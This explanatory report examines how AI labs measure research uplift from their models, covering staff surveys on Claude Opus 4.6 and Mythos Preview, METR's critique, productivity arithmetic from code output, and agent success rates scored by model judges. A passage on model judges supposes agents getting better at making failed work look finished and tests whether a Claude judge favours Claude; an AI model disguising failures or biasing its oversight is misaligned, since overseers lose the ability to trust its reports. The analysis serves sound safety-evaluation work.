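There are also reasons to doubt the value figures. METR designed two of the questions to get roughly matching answers, but the answers did not match. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work from two of the seven and was confident that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may lean towards people with strong views about AI.

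The median respondent also recalled an uplift of 1.3 times for March 2025. This is close to what the developers in the 2025 trial had expected and well above what METR measured, although those developers were an unusual group. Surveys may agree with each other only because their respondents share a widespread belief.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Trials take months, but labs often have to judge a new model within weeks, so they survey staff instead. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic asked 16 staff members whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work as an agent). Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

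Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It had some reason to, because several had contradicted themselves, for example by doubting elsewhere in the survey that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that each of the five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

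In May 2026, METR published two versions of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Its most serious objection to the questionnaire is that the lowest probability anyone could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who saw a 45% chance that the model would soon replace junior researchers had to choose the same answer as someone who saw no chance, even though that difference matters most for a decision about catastrophic risk.

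METR also thought the framing might have pushed answers downwards. The survey's title included the safety level at stake, and staff read in the opening that their answers were a main input to the decision. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated this as a minor issue. The framing nudges honest respondents, and anyone with a stake in the launch can see from it which answer would be convenient.

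Anthropic followed up with the people whose answers implied high risk, but not with the eleven whose answers implied low risk, some of whom could also have misread the threshold. People may also find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than on a form. METR had no particular reason to suspect strong pressure in this case, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

One of the five never went back and answered the question. Anthropic judged that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR treated this as a significant issue in its original review but left the issue out of the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people saw less than a 50% chance, some of them only after follow-up, and one gave no usable answer.

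METR listed the sample size as another minor weakness. Suppose a share p of all research staff would say yes, and Anthropic had drawn 16 of them at random. The chance of getting no yes answers would be (1 − p)¹⁶, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.17. Zero out of 16 is therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with as many as 17% of the staff saying yes. With 15 usable answers, the limit is 18%. To lower it to 1%, Anthropic would have needed to ask 299 people and get no yes answers.

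The survey's apparent precision came mostly from the private follow-up conversations, and much less from the sample size. If the five original answers stand, the same method gives an upper limit of about 55%.

Both percentages describe opinion among staff, not the probability that the model meets the threshold. All 16 could put the chance at 40% and still answer "unlikely". They could also all be wrong, since they use the same model with the same tools and may not have found its best use. Conversely, a few people might say yes only because their own work is unusually easy to automate. METR was especially sceptical that staff could judge how much a model they had barely used might improve with better tooling.

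The next survey had the same weakness. Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6. One said the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four saw a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic did not follow up with them this time, though it suspected that the numbers would have fallen if it had.

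The published results suggest a sharp rise, from 0 of 16 to 5 of 18, but the earlier figure was 5 of 16 before the follow-up. The raw answers therefore barely changed between two models that Anthropic considered very different. Samples this small could easily hide a large change, and whether they set off a trigger might depend on whether anyone followed up with respondents to clarify their answers.

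Anthropic used more than the second survey to rule out the threshold. It said its main reason was daily experience of the model at work, and it published examples of the model's failures. In one, a user kept finding factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, even after asking it twice to check the facts. Outsiders can learn more from such examples than from survey totals because they can judge whether a competent junior researcher would have made the same mistakes.

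### "Four times" the output

Surveys about uplift yield numbers that are easier to quote than those from surveys about replacement. The 16 people who judged Opus 4.6 estimated productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice the output. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Mythos Preview, and the median respondent estimated about four times as much output as without any AI. This poll was separate from Anthropic's earlier survey of 132 engineers and researchers about how they used Claude.

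The system card for Mythos Preview first reported the figure in April, as a geometric mean "on the order of 4×", without giving the wording of the question. Ryan Greenblatt objected in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that nobody outside the company could tell what "productivity" meant or how much Anthropic believed the number. He listed four things it might mean.

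| Notion | What the factor of X means |
|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | AI is as useful as having every employee work X times faster at everything, with no AI |
| Parallel labour acceleration | AI is as useful as having X times as many staff, with the same mix of skills and knowledge but no AI |
| Current work acceleration | Last week's work would have taken X times as long without AI |
| Fraction of work done by AI | AI did a certain share of the work, such as lines of code, with no direct conversion to X |

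The same number means very different things in different rows. Suppose a project has eight steps that must happen in order, and each takes one person a week of thought. If everyone works four times faster, the project takes two weeks. If the company instead hires three more people for every one it has, the project may still take eight weeks, because the new hires can't start a step until the previous one ends. Greenblatt therefore counts a given parallel acceleration as worth much less than the same serial acceleration. Current work acceleration has the flaw that METR found in measures of speed, because last week's work includes tasks that were worth doing only because AI reduced the effort they took.

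Greenblatt's best guess, held with low confidence, was that serial labour acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55 times, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he came to believe it was 4, he would roughly halve his median estimate of the time until AI matches people at AI research, from five years to two and a half. The two readings of the survey answer therefore lead to quite different views of how urgent the safeguards are.

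Speedup factors of 4 and 1.55 can both be accurate if they cover different work. Suppose AI quadruples someone's speed on half of their old work, such as coding, and does nothing for the other half, such as meetings and deciding what to try next. Forty hours of the old work now takes 5 + 20 = 25 hours. That person may well say they get four times as much done on their coding projects, but their serial acceleration is only 40/25 = 1.6.

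Anthropic's later article *When AI builds itself* specifies that the 130 people compared their output on "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless", which excludes at least some of the extra projects that exist only because of AI. The article also says the true uplift in March was probably "somewhat lower", because many respondents may not have thought hard about the definition, and it cites METR's work on overestimates. Anthropic still considers it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

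The remaining evidence is a poll and a dissenting estimate, neither of which is a measurement. Greenblatt was judging from outside the company. The 130 people polled were inside it, but METR describes the poll as a Slack poll, so they probably didn't reflect for long. METR's own experience suggests that the true figure is below 4, but not how far below. Developers in the 2025 trial overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25 estimated against 0.84 measured), and the same error would reduce 4 to about 2.7. But it would be wrong to apply that error as a fixed correction, because nobody knows whether people overstate a large gain by the same proportion as a small one.

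### What a usable survey would ask

Better surveys are cheap compared with trials, and both METR and Greenblatt want labs to run them. Their suggestions point to questions along these lines, each with a free numerical answer:

- Without AI, how many months would you have needed to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- If the company took away all AI tools, how many times faster would everyone have to work, at every part of their jobs, to make up for it?
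- What is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that this model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher in your area within three months?

Letting respondents enter any percentage fixes the problem with the lowest answer option. METR would also accept an added option such as "<1% chance". The lab should use neutral wording and publish it in full, along with how long respondents took to answer and how much they had used the model.

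Whom to ask is less clear. METR wants larger samples, and its survey report recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may see more clearly what an individual contributes. Greenblatt cares less about an unbiased sample than about respondents who understand the definitions exactly and are interested in forecasting. Anthropic deliberately included people other than its heaviest users in the 16-person survey because the heaviest users' work might be unusually easy to automate, though it admitted that people with little experience of a model cannot judge it well. A lab can ask all these groups if it reports their answers separately. A single median would hide useful disagreement, for example if managers said 1.5 and engineers said 4.

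Any follow-up should cover a random selection of respondents, including those who gave reassuring answers, and the lab should publish the results from before and after the follow-up. Greenblatt would prefer an outside body to run the survey and ask the same questions at every company. That body, rather than the employer, would then also have the awkward conversation with the respondent.

Repeating the survey with the same people makes it even more useful. If staff always overstate their uplift by half, a rise in their answers from 2 times to 3 times reflects a real increase of 50%. But the error may change. For example, people who hear about METR's trial may lower their estimates, as METR's own staff perhaps did. METR therefore also proposes comparing people's forecasts for the coming year with what they report a year later. Its 349 respondents expected an uplift of 2.5 times by March 2027.

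METR asked people how much they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. Some named more than their whole salary, and METR considers the evidence weak, partly because employers rather than employees get most of the benefit. It suggests asking employers instead, and taking the tools away from some people for a month so that the answers have consequences. METR could also use those months to measure how much work gets done without AI, which the failed trial had set out to do.

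Anthropic did not set a cutoff for the 16-person survey in advance, though doing so would have been easy. It said only that a model at the threshold should draw many yes answers across most or all research areas. The survey drew five yes answers out of 16, which might or might not count as many, and anyone deciding would already have seen the result. A survey can work as a usage trigger only if the lab writes down beforehand which answers, from how many people, will start a review.

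## From lines of code to the speed of research: the arithmetic

A lab can count its code automatically, so measuring code output costs much less than running a trial and depends less on opinion than a survey does. But no lab's threshold mentions lines of code, so a lab has to convert the count into researcher uplift, and then that uplift into research speedup.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer had merged 8 times as much finished code per day into the shared codebase in the second quarter as in 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR published a note on what the 8-fold figure would imply for research. The modelling is Kwa's own, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it.

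### From code output to researcher uplift

Kwa's calculation uses three quantities:

- M, the code output factor, is the amount of code per person now divided by the amount before AI.
- b, the coding share, is the fraction of their time that researchers spent coding before AI.
- s, the elasticity of substitution, describes how easily more code can make up for less of everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results.

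Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine into output. The simplest common one, called Cobb-Douglas, treats research output Y as

Y = C^b × O^(1−b)

where C is the quantity of code and O is the quantity of other work. Suppose AI multiplies code by M and does nothing for other work. Researcher uplift U, the ratio of the new output to the old, is then

U = M^b

With M = 8 and b = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. This is serial uplift, as if everyone worked 2.83 times faster.

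Kwa chose b = 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values people considered reasonable when asked, and acknowledged that a fuller analysis should vary it. The choice matters because the same 8-fold rise gives an uplift of 2 if researchers spent a third of their time coding before AI, but 4.3 if they spent 70%.

### Why the answer barely depends on s at M = 8

Cobb-Douglas assumes that s = 1. If s is lower, code and other work are complements, like left and right shoes, and extra code is of little use without more of the rest. If s is higher, they are substitutes, like butter and margarine. Nobody knows which describes AI research better, so Kwa also used a more general function that allows any value of s:

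Y = [b·C^r + (1 − b)·O^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Kwa assumed that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research, both before and after AI. Let g be the coding speedup, meaning the code a person produces per hour of coding now compared with before. Then

U = [b·g^(s−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(s−1))

M = g^s ÷ U^(s−1)

A lab can observe M but not g. For any assumed s, it can solve the two equations for g and U. (At s = 1 the exponent in the first equation is undefined, but as s approaches 1 the answer approaches M^b.)

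The coding speedup differs from M because people change how they spend their time. At s = 0.5, an 8-fold rise in code means that people code 23 times as fast but have cut coding from 50% of their time to 17%, because other work has become the bottleneck. At s = 2, the same rise means that they code only 4.8 times as fast but spend 83% of their time on it. The uplift is similar in both cases, at 2.75 in the first and 2.91 in the second.

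Kwa's approximation for values of s near 1 explains why:

ln U ≈ b·ln M + b(1 − b)·[(ln M)²/2 − ln M]·(s − 1)

Raising s has two opposite effects. The first term in the square brackets is positive because faster coding is worth more when code can replace other work. The second is negative because people with a higher s put more hours into coding, so a smaller coding speedup can explain the same M. The effects cancel when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.39. Anthropic's figure of 8 happened to be close to this value.

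An observed M also rules out some values of s. If s were 0, output would depend entirely on the scarcer input, and with b = 0.5 the amount of code could at most double. At s = 0.3, people would have to code about 114 times as fast and spend 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa considers implausibly low.

### From uplift to research speedup

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI that writes code does not supply more of it. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, estimates the combined effect as

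R = U^0.55 × K^0.45

where R is the research speedup and K is the factor by which compute for experiments has grown. Setting K = 1 isolates the contribution of AI. An uplift of 2.83 then gives a research speedup of 1.77, and doubling the speed of research takes an uplift of about 3.5.

The exponents are Greenblatt's judgement rather than measurements. He finds it somewhat plausible that the exponent on labour is as high as 0.7 or as low as 0.3. A doubling would need an uplift of 2.7 if the exponent is 0.7, and 10 if it is 0.3.

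Kwa treats a doubled R as the point at which Anthropic would reach its acceleration threshold. But the threshold concerns the rate of capability progress, and models also improve because labs train them with more compute. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, so the rate of capability progress rises by a factor of

P = (2/3)·R + 1/3

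A research speedup (R) of 1.77 therefore multiplies the rate of capability progress by only about 1.5. Doubling that rate requires an R of 2.5, which takes an uplift of about 5.3. That uplift is the more relevant figure for Anthropic's threshold.

Other estimates are higher still. Greenblatt understands that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model would require an uplift of around 8. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview said that doubling overall progress would take uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". If "what we observe" meant the fourfold gain in its staff poll, the required uplift is about 40. In Greenblatt's formulas, an uplift of 40 would mean an exponent on labour of about 0.25 instead of 0.55. Greenblatt was very sceptical of Anthropic's estimate, and the company had not published the calculation behind it. Two people who agreed on the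 uplift could therefore still disagree about how close the lab was to the threshold.

Growth in compute can also speed up research a great deal without any help from AI. Kwa puts the growth at threefold a year, which alone raises research output by a factor of 3^0.45, or about 1.6. If compute grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would move about 5.1 times as fast. AI would account for a factor of 2, and compute for a factor of about 2.5 that a trigger based on uplift alone would miss.

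### Verbose code, barely useful code and misallocated time

All these results assume that a line of code is worth as much now as before AI. Kwa gives three plausible reasons it might not be.

AI may use more lines to do the same job. METR's 2025 trial offers some evidence of this. The ten developers who did tasks both with and without access to AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa calls the central estimate of 1.83 "sketchy", but adjusting for it would reduce the 8-fold figure to 4.4 and the uplift to about 2.1.

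The timing of the rise in code per person suggests that wordier code explains only part of it. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa had heard that the newer models were not much wordier than the older ones. But code could still get wordier as it is produced faster, because people would no longer have time to read it and notice the bloat.

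People also use AI to write code that wouldn't be worth writing by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include making a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Kwa suggests that such code might be only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. If people use their time sensibly, someone who can produce it 25 times as fast as core code written by hand would do so only if each piece were worth at least 1/25 as much.

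Anthropic gives a more useful example of work that AI made possible. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. As with the website in METR's example, the time saved probably overstates the value of the work.

The third reason is that people may not use their time sensibly. The formulas estimate the value of code from researchers' choices, assuming that if they spend more time coding, coding has become more productive. But they may also spend more time coding because directing agents can be fun or because managers encourage it.

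Kwa also considered a case in which AI speeds up routine code 27-fold but high-stakes code only 3-fold. The 8-fold figure then gives an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much of the old coding time was routine. Adding the central correction for wordiness lowers the range to 1.84 to 2.08.

Other errors would make the estimate too low. The calculation assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If AI also made people 1.3 times as fast at other work, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa concluded that uplift from coding agents at Anthropic was probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5.

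Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from a single metric. Rush pointed out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the true increase is closer to 2.5-fold, which gives an uplift of only about 1.6. Both corrections are modest, and no published data rule them out.

### The 45-fold figure

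Anthropic's average daily volume of code per engineer from July to September was more than 45 times the average for 2024, according to its amended share prospectus, as quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The original prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dates from October 26, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company amended it a week later.

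TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reports that Anthropic again warned that the figure measures code volume, not an equal gain in productivity. The article's headline still presents the figure as 45 times the productivity.

Kwa's note predates this figure, but the same formulas apply. The table uses them with M = 45, b still at 0.5 and no corrections, then applies Greenblatt's conversions. The second column gives the uplift at M = 8 for comparison.

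| s | Uplift at M = 8 | Uplift at M = 45 | Coding speedup at M = 45 | Time spent coding at M = 45 | Research speedup | Rate of capability progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 | 550 | 4% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 2.80 | 4.9 | 116 | 19% | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 | 45 | 50% | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1.5 | 2.86 | 9.6 | 27 | 84% | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 | 23 | 96% | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The estimated uplift now more than triples between s = 0.5 and s = 2, whereas at M = 8 it changed by 6%. Because M is so far above 7.39, the two opposite effects no longer cancel, and near s = 1 the estimate is about 40 times as sensitive to s as before. The extreme rows are also hard to believe, since they imply that Anthropic's engineers either hardly code at all or do almost nothing else.

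In every row, research moves at least twice as fast, but the rate of capability progress doubles only in the bottom three. The uncertainty in Greenblatt's exponents widens the range further. The research speedup could be as low as 1.5 with an exponent on labour of 0.3, or as high as 5.8 with an exponent of 0.7.

The corrections can also change whether the estimate crosses the line. At s = 1, capability progress doubles if true code output is up 28-fold, so the estimate falls below the line if AI code is more than 1.6 times as wordy. METR's central estimate of wordiness is higher than that. Rush's two corrections together divide M by about 3, reducing it to about 15. The uplift is then between 3.2 and 4.7, the research speedup between 1.9 and 2.3, and the rate of capability progress between 1.6 and 1.9. The range is narrower because 15 is closer to the value of M at which s has no effect.

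A 45-fold rise is therefore a good reason to start a review, but it is poor evidence of whether a lab has doubled its rate of progress, because defensible assumptions give speedups both below and above twofold.

### Whether the two figures count the same thing

If output had kept growing at its average pace from late 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, it would have reached about 14 times the baseline in the third quarter. The reported figure is three times that. Newer models may have caused a real increase, but a change in how Anthropic counts code or people could also explain some of it.

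The baselines are nearly the same. The prospectus compares with 2024. The June article uses 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another, while Kwa reads the article's chart as comparing with 2021–2024. Anthropic says that code per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, so it hardly matters whether the baseline is 2024 or 2021–2024. Including 2025, when output had begun to climb, would raise the baseline and make the later increase look smaller.

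How engineers are counted is a bigger problem. The June chart divided code by the number of "active contributors", which Anthropic defined as anyone who had authored code in the past twelve months. Europa Press quotes a sentence from the prospectus that refers to code "per engineer" without defining the term. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Technical Expert* (2026) reports that designers and product managers on one of Anthropic's teams now commit code directly. Under the June definition, they count as contributors, which lowers the average if they write less code than everyone else. If the later figure is all the code divided by only the number of people employed as engineers, their code raises the average instead.

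The percentage also depends on what counts as code. The June figure covered merged code, while the prospectus refers to code contributed to the codebase, which probably means the same thing. According to Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, AI wrote closer to 50% of Anthropic's merged lines when the post appeared, but probably closer to 90% of all useful code, including scripts run only once.

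Both figures are averages, so a few people running large numbers of agents could account for much of the increase. Suppose 90 engineers in a group of 100 write 10 times as much code as before and the other 10 write 360 times as much. The average is 45, and applying Kwa's formula to it gives an uplift of 6.7. Applying the formula to each person (with s = 1) and then averaging gives 4.7.

Without the definitions, an outsider cannot treat the change from 8 to 45 as growth in one quarter. A lab that wants to use code output as a usage trigger should set the definitions in advance, and recalculate the earlier figures if the definitions change.

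### Data that would narrow the range

The most useful additional figure would be the share of time people now spend coding, because it removes the need to guess s. If the share is t, the coding speedup is M × b ÷ t, and s follows from the same equations. With M = 45, a coding share of 30% gives an uplift of 5.6, and a share of 70% gives 8.1. Even a rough time survey would rule out much of the range from 3.7 to 12.2. Classifying researchers' screen activity, as Chan and colleagues propose, would supply this figure.

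The lab would have to decide whether directing agents and reviewing their work count as coding. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. If review counts as other work, this bottleneck suggests a value of s below 1 and a result in the lower half of the range. The lab would have to apply the same definition to the period before AI, or the comparison of time shares would not be valid.

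The coding share before AI matters even more, and a lab can no longer observe it directly. If the share was a third rather than a half, the 45-fold figure gives an uplift of 3.6 rather than 6.7 at s = 1. Calendars and project records from 2024 may help reconstruct it, and people who worked then can still describe how they spent their days.

To correct M itself, the lab could track how much code survives. Suppose that 90% of the lines merged in 2024 were still in use six months later, but only 60% of the lines merged now are. Surviving output would have risen 30-fold rather than 45-fold, and the uplift at s = 1 would fall to 5.5. Survival is an imperfect guide to value, since researchers often discard useful code quickly and can leave useless code untouched for years.

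The lab could therefore also take a random sample of merged changes and ask the people responsible how many hours of their own work they would have given up to get each one. An answer of "none" would identify code that is barely useful, and comparing the average with a sample from 2024 would show how much less a typical line is worth now. These answers are opinions, with the faults of any survey, but each concerns a specific change that a second person can also judge.

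## Agents at work inside the lab: success rates and share of research

A lab can use transcripts of its agents' work to find out whether the agents finish the jobs researchers give them, which the volume of code they write does not show. Each transcript records what the person asked for, what the agent did and how the person replied. The lab can estimate the production success rate from a sample of transcripts, and the AI-led share if it also has records of how people do the rest of its research.

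### Agent hours and spending

Agents' running time is the easiest thing to count. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that until June, the agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, spread over many agents working at once, including subagents that other agents start. The figure measures running time, not output, so an agent that took twice as long over the same job would add twice as many hours.

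Spending on inference (the computing needed to run a model) has also grown. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These figures would change if OpenAI changed its prices, so a trigger based on spending would have to hold prices fixed. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

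*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. This doesn't mean Anthropic was twice as far along as OpenAI, because its figure covers the whole company and only interactive agents, while OpenAI's covers the research organisation and most kinds of agent use.

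More agent hours may not produce proportionally more research, because people have to direct the agents and check their work. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

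### How a lab decides that an agent succeeded

To measure success, a lab samples sessions and sorts them by difficulty. OpenAI sorts tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Anthropic sorts them into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended tasks. In an open-ended task, the engineer has no clear specification and isn't sure what the answer will look like. A model then reads each transcript and judges whether the agent did what the person wanted. The lab also counts interventions, in which the person corrects the agent, redirects it or takes over.

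OpenAI found that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 at several levels of difficulty. But someone had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An 80% success rate on those tasks, for example, would mean that agents completed under 40% of them without help.

OpenAI announced in the same publication that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intervention data are compatible with this claim, since the definition allows for human direction, but they also show that the system was far from replacing a researcher.

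In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. Anthropic estimates the work would normally have taken two to three days.

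The two labs' success rates are not directly comparable because the labs define success differently. If an agent misreads a request, the researcher corrects it and the agent finishes the job, OpenAI can count this as a success with one intervention. Anthropic would not count it, because its definition requires the agent to succeed clearly without corrections. Anthropic's stricter definition is a better fit for a threshold about replacing researchers, while OpenAI's fits a threshold about assisting them.

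A success rate also depends on which tasks the lab leaves out. OpenAI excludes tasks whose outcome its classifier could not determine. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 tasks, 600 have a clear outcome, and 480 of those succeed. The published rate would be 80%, but the true rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. A lab should publish the share of tasks with uncertain outcomes alongside the success rate.

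Small samples are another source of error. OpenAI omits data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users from its graph. Even with 50 independent sessions, a measured success rate of 76% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. A lab is likely to have the least data on long, difficult tasks, which matter most for a threshold.

### When the judge is also a model

A model judge can mistake a confident failure for a success, or reject good work. Let a be the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it wrongly passes. If the true success rate is p, the judge will report

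q = a·p + f·(1 − p)

and the lab can recover the true rate with

p = (q − f) ÷ (a − f)

Suppose the judge marks 95% of true successes and 20% of failures as successes. A reported success rate of 76% then means a true rate of about 75%, because the errors nearly cancel. But a reported 26%, the rate for Anthropic's open-ended tasks six months earlier, would mean a true rate of only 8%. The true improvement would be 67 points instead of the reported 50, because a judge with constant error rates understates progress.

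If the judge's error rates change over time, the reported success rate can rise even when the true rate does not. For example, f will rise if agents get better at making failed work look finished. If the true success rate stays at 60% and a stays at 95%, an increase in f from 10% to 40% would raise the reported rate from 61% to 73%. A lab can guard against this by having people check a random sample of the judge's verdicts each quarter. When it replaces the judge, it should also run the new judge on old sessions.

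In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with its Claude Code product, Anthropic warns that transcripts may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the truth. It checked some of its classifiers against automatic records instead. More than 90% of the sessions a model had labelled as creating or changing code did show code changes. This confirms the kind of work done, but not that the code did what the user wanted.

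The same study used two definitions of success. A session counts as a "judged success" if a model rates it, based on the transcript, as having achieved the user's aim. A "verified success" also requires hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching code commit or the user's explicit confirmation. Among users with at least intermediate expertise in the task, 91% to 92% of sessions were judged at least partly successful, but only 28% to 33% were verified successes. A trigger set at 80% would therefore already have been crossed by the judged measure but not by the verified one.

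Verified success has its own bias, because many useful sessions leave no hard evidence. A session that produces a plan, for example, has no tests to pass. Anthropic found that managers had the highest verified success rate in coding sessions, and suggested that they may be more likely to say when they got what they asked for. A lab using success rates as a trigger could report both measures and investigate if they start to diverge.

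In a related task, Anthropic tested whether a Claude judge favours Claude. It asked models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had led a session off course. The judge, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion of the best model, Mythos Preview, to the researcher's step 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A judge that always favoured AI would have chosen the models in both sets, so the result is reassuring about favouritism in choosing between two next steps. The test did not measure how often the judge passes failed sessions.

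Anthropic's definition also becomes less reliable as agents multiply, because it treats the absence of corrections as part of success, and people can't correct work they haven't read. If each researcher supervises more agents and reads less of their output, corrections will fall even if the agents make as many mistakes as before. To tell whether a fall in corrections reflects fewer mistakes or less reading, the lab could pay people to review a few sessions in full, then compare the errors they find with those the original users caught.

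Some evidence of agents' success does not depend on a judge. OpenAI found that the number of posts had fallen in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and it knew of no other staffed channel that had taken up the questions. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers. These changes are hard to convert into a success rate, but they suggest that agents were solving problems that had previously taken up a colleague's time.

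### Why the total can fall while agents improve

In the example below, a lab gives its agents 1,000 tasks in each of two periods, with more hard tasks in the later period because the agents have improved.

| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 810 of 900 succeed (90%) | 475 of 500 succeed (95%) |
| Hard tasks | 30 of 100 succeed (30%) | 250 of 500 succeed (50%) |
| All tasks | 840 of 1,000 (84%) | 725 of 1,000 (72.5%) |
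| Fixed mix, 90% easy | 84% | 90.5% |
| Fixed mix, 50% easy | 60% | 72.5% |

The agents improved at both kinds of task, but their overall success rate fell by 11.5 points because hard tasks grew from a tenth of the work to half. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. A trigger set to go off when the overall rate passed 85% would not have gone off in either period, although the agents completed more than eight times as many hard tasks in the later one.

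The remedy is to hold the task mix constant. The lab chooses a weight for each level of difficulty, multiplies it by the success rate at that level, and adds up the results. With the earlier mix, the later rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%. With an even mix, the rate rises from 60% to 72.5%. The rate improves under both mixes, but by different amounts, so the lab has to choose the weights before it sees the results. For a threshold about replacing researchers, the weights should reflect all the work a research team does, including tasks that nobody yet gives to agents.

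It is difficult to sort tasks well enough to hold their mix constant. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of customers' Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to 20%. The estimated value of the average session, based on what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27%. Value also rose within categories, by about 32% for fixing code and 43% for building something new, so a lab that held the mix constant only by type of work would miss much of the change. Staff can also shift the mix toward smaller tasks. Anthropic's earlier study of its own employees found that they used Claude for small fixes as well.

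Anthropic's 76% figure covers a single tier, which avoids the worst of the problem, but the tasks within that tier may have changed. The 50-point rise understates Claude's improvement if engineers brought harder open-ended problems in May than six months before, and overstates it if they had learned to give better instructions. Expertise made a difference in the customer study, where people the classifier rated as novices at a task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, about half the rate of more experienced users.

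A lab could check for such changes by saving a sample of real tasks, with the code and data as they stood at the time, and giving the same tasks to each new model. The lab would have to keep these tasks out of the training data. It could not reproduce the original conversations, because a different agent would have prompted different replies from the researcher, so the method would be most useful for tasks that need few replies.

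### Tasks that the users did not choose

Researchers tend to give agents the tasks they expect agents to do well. If staff delegate 40% of their tasks and the agents complete 76% of those, the agents have completed about 30% of all the tasks.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in an October 2025 paper of the same name, avoids this selection. It gives agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

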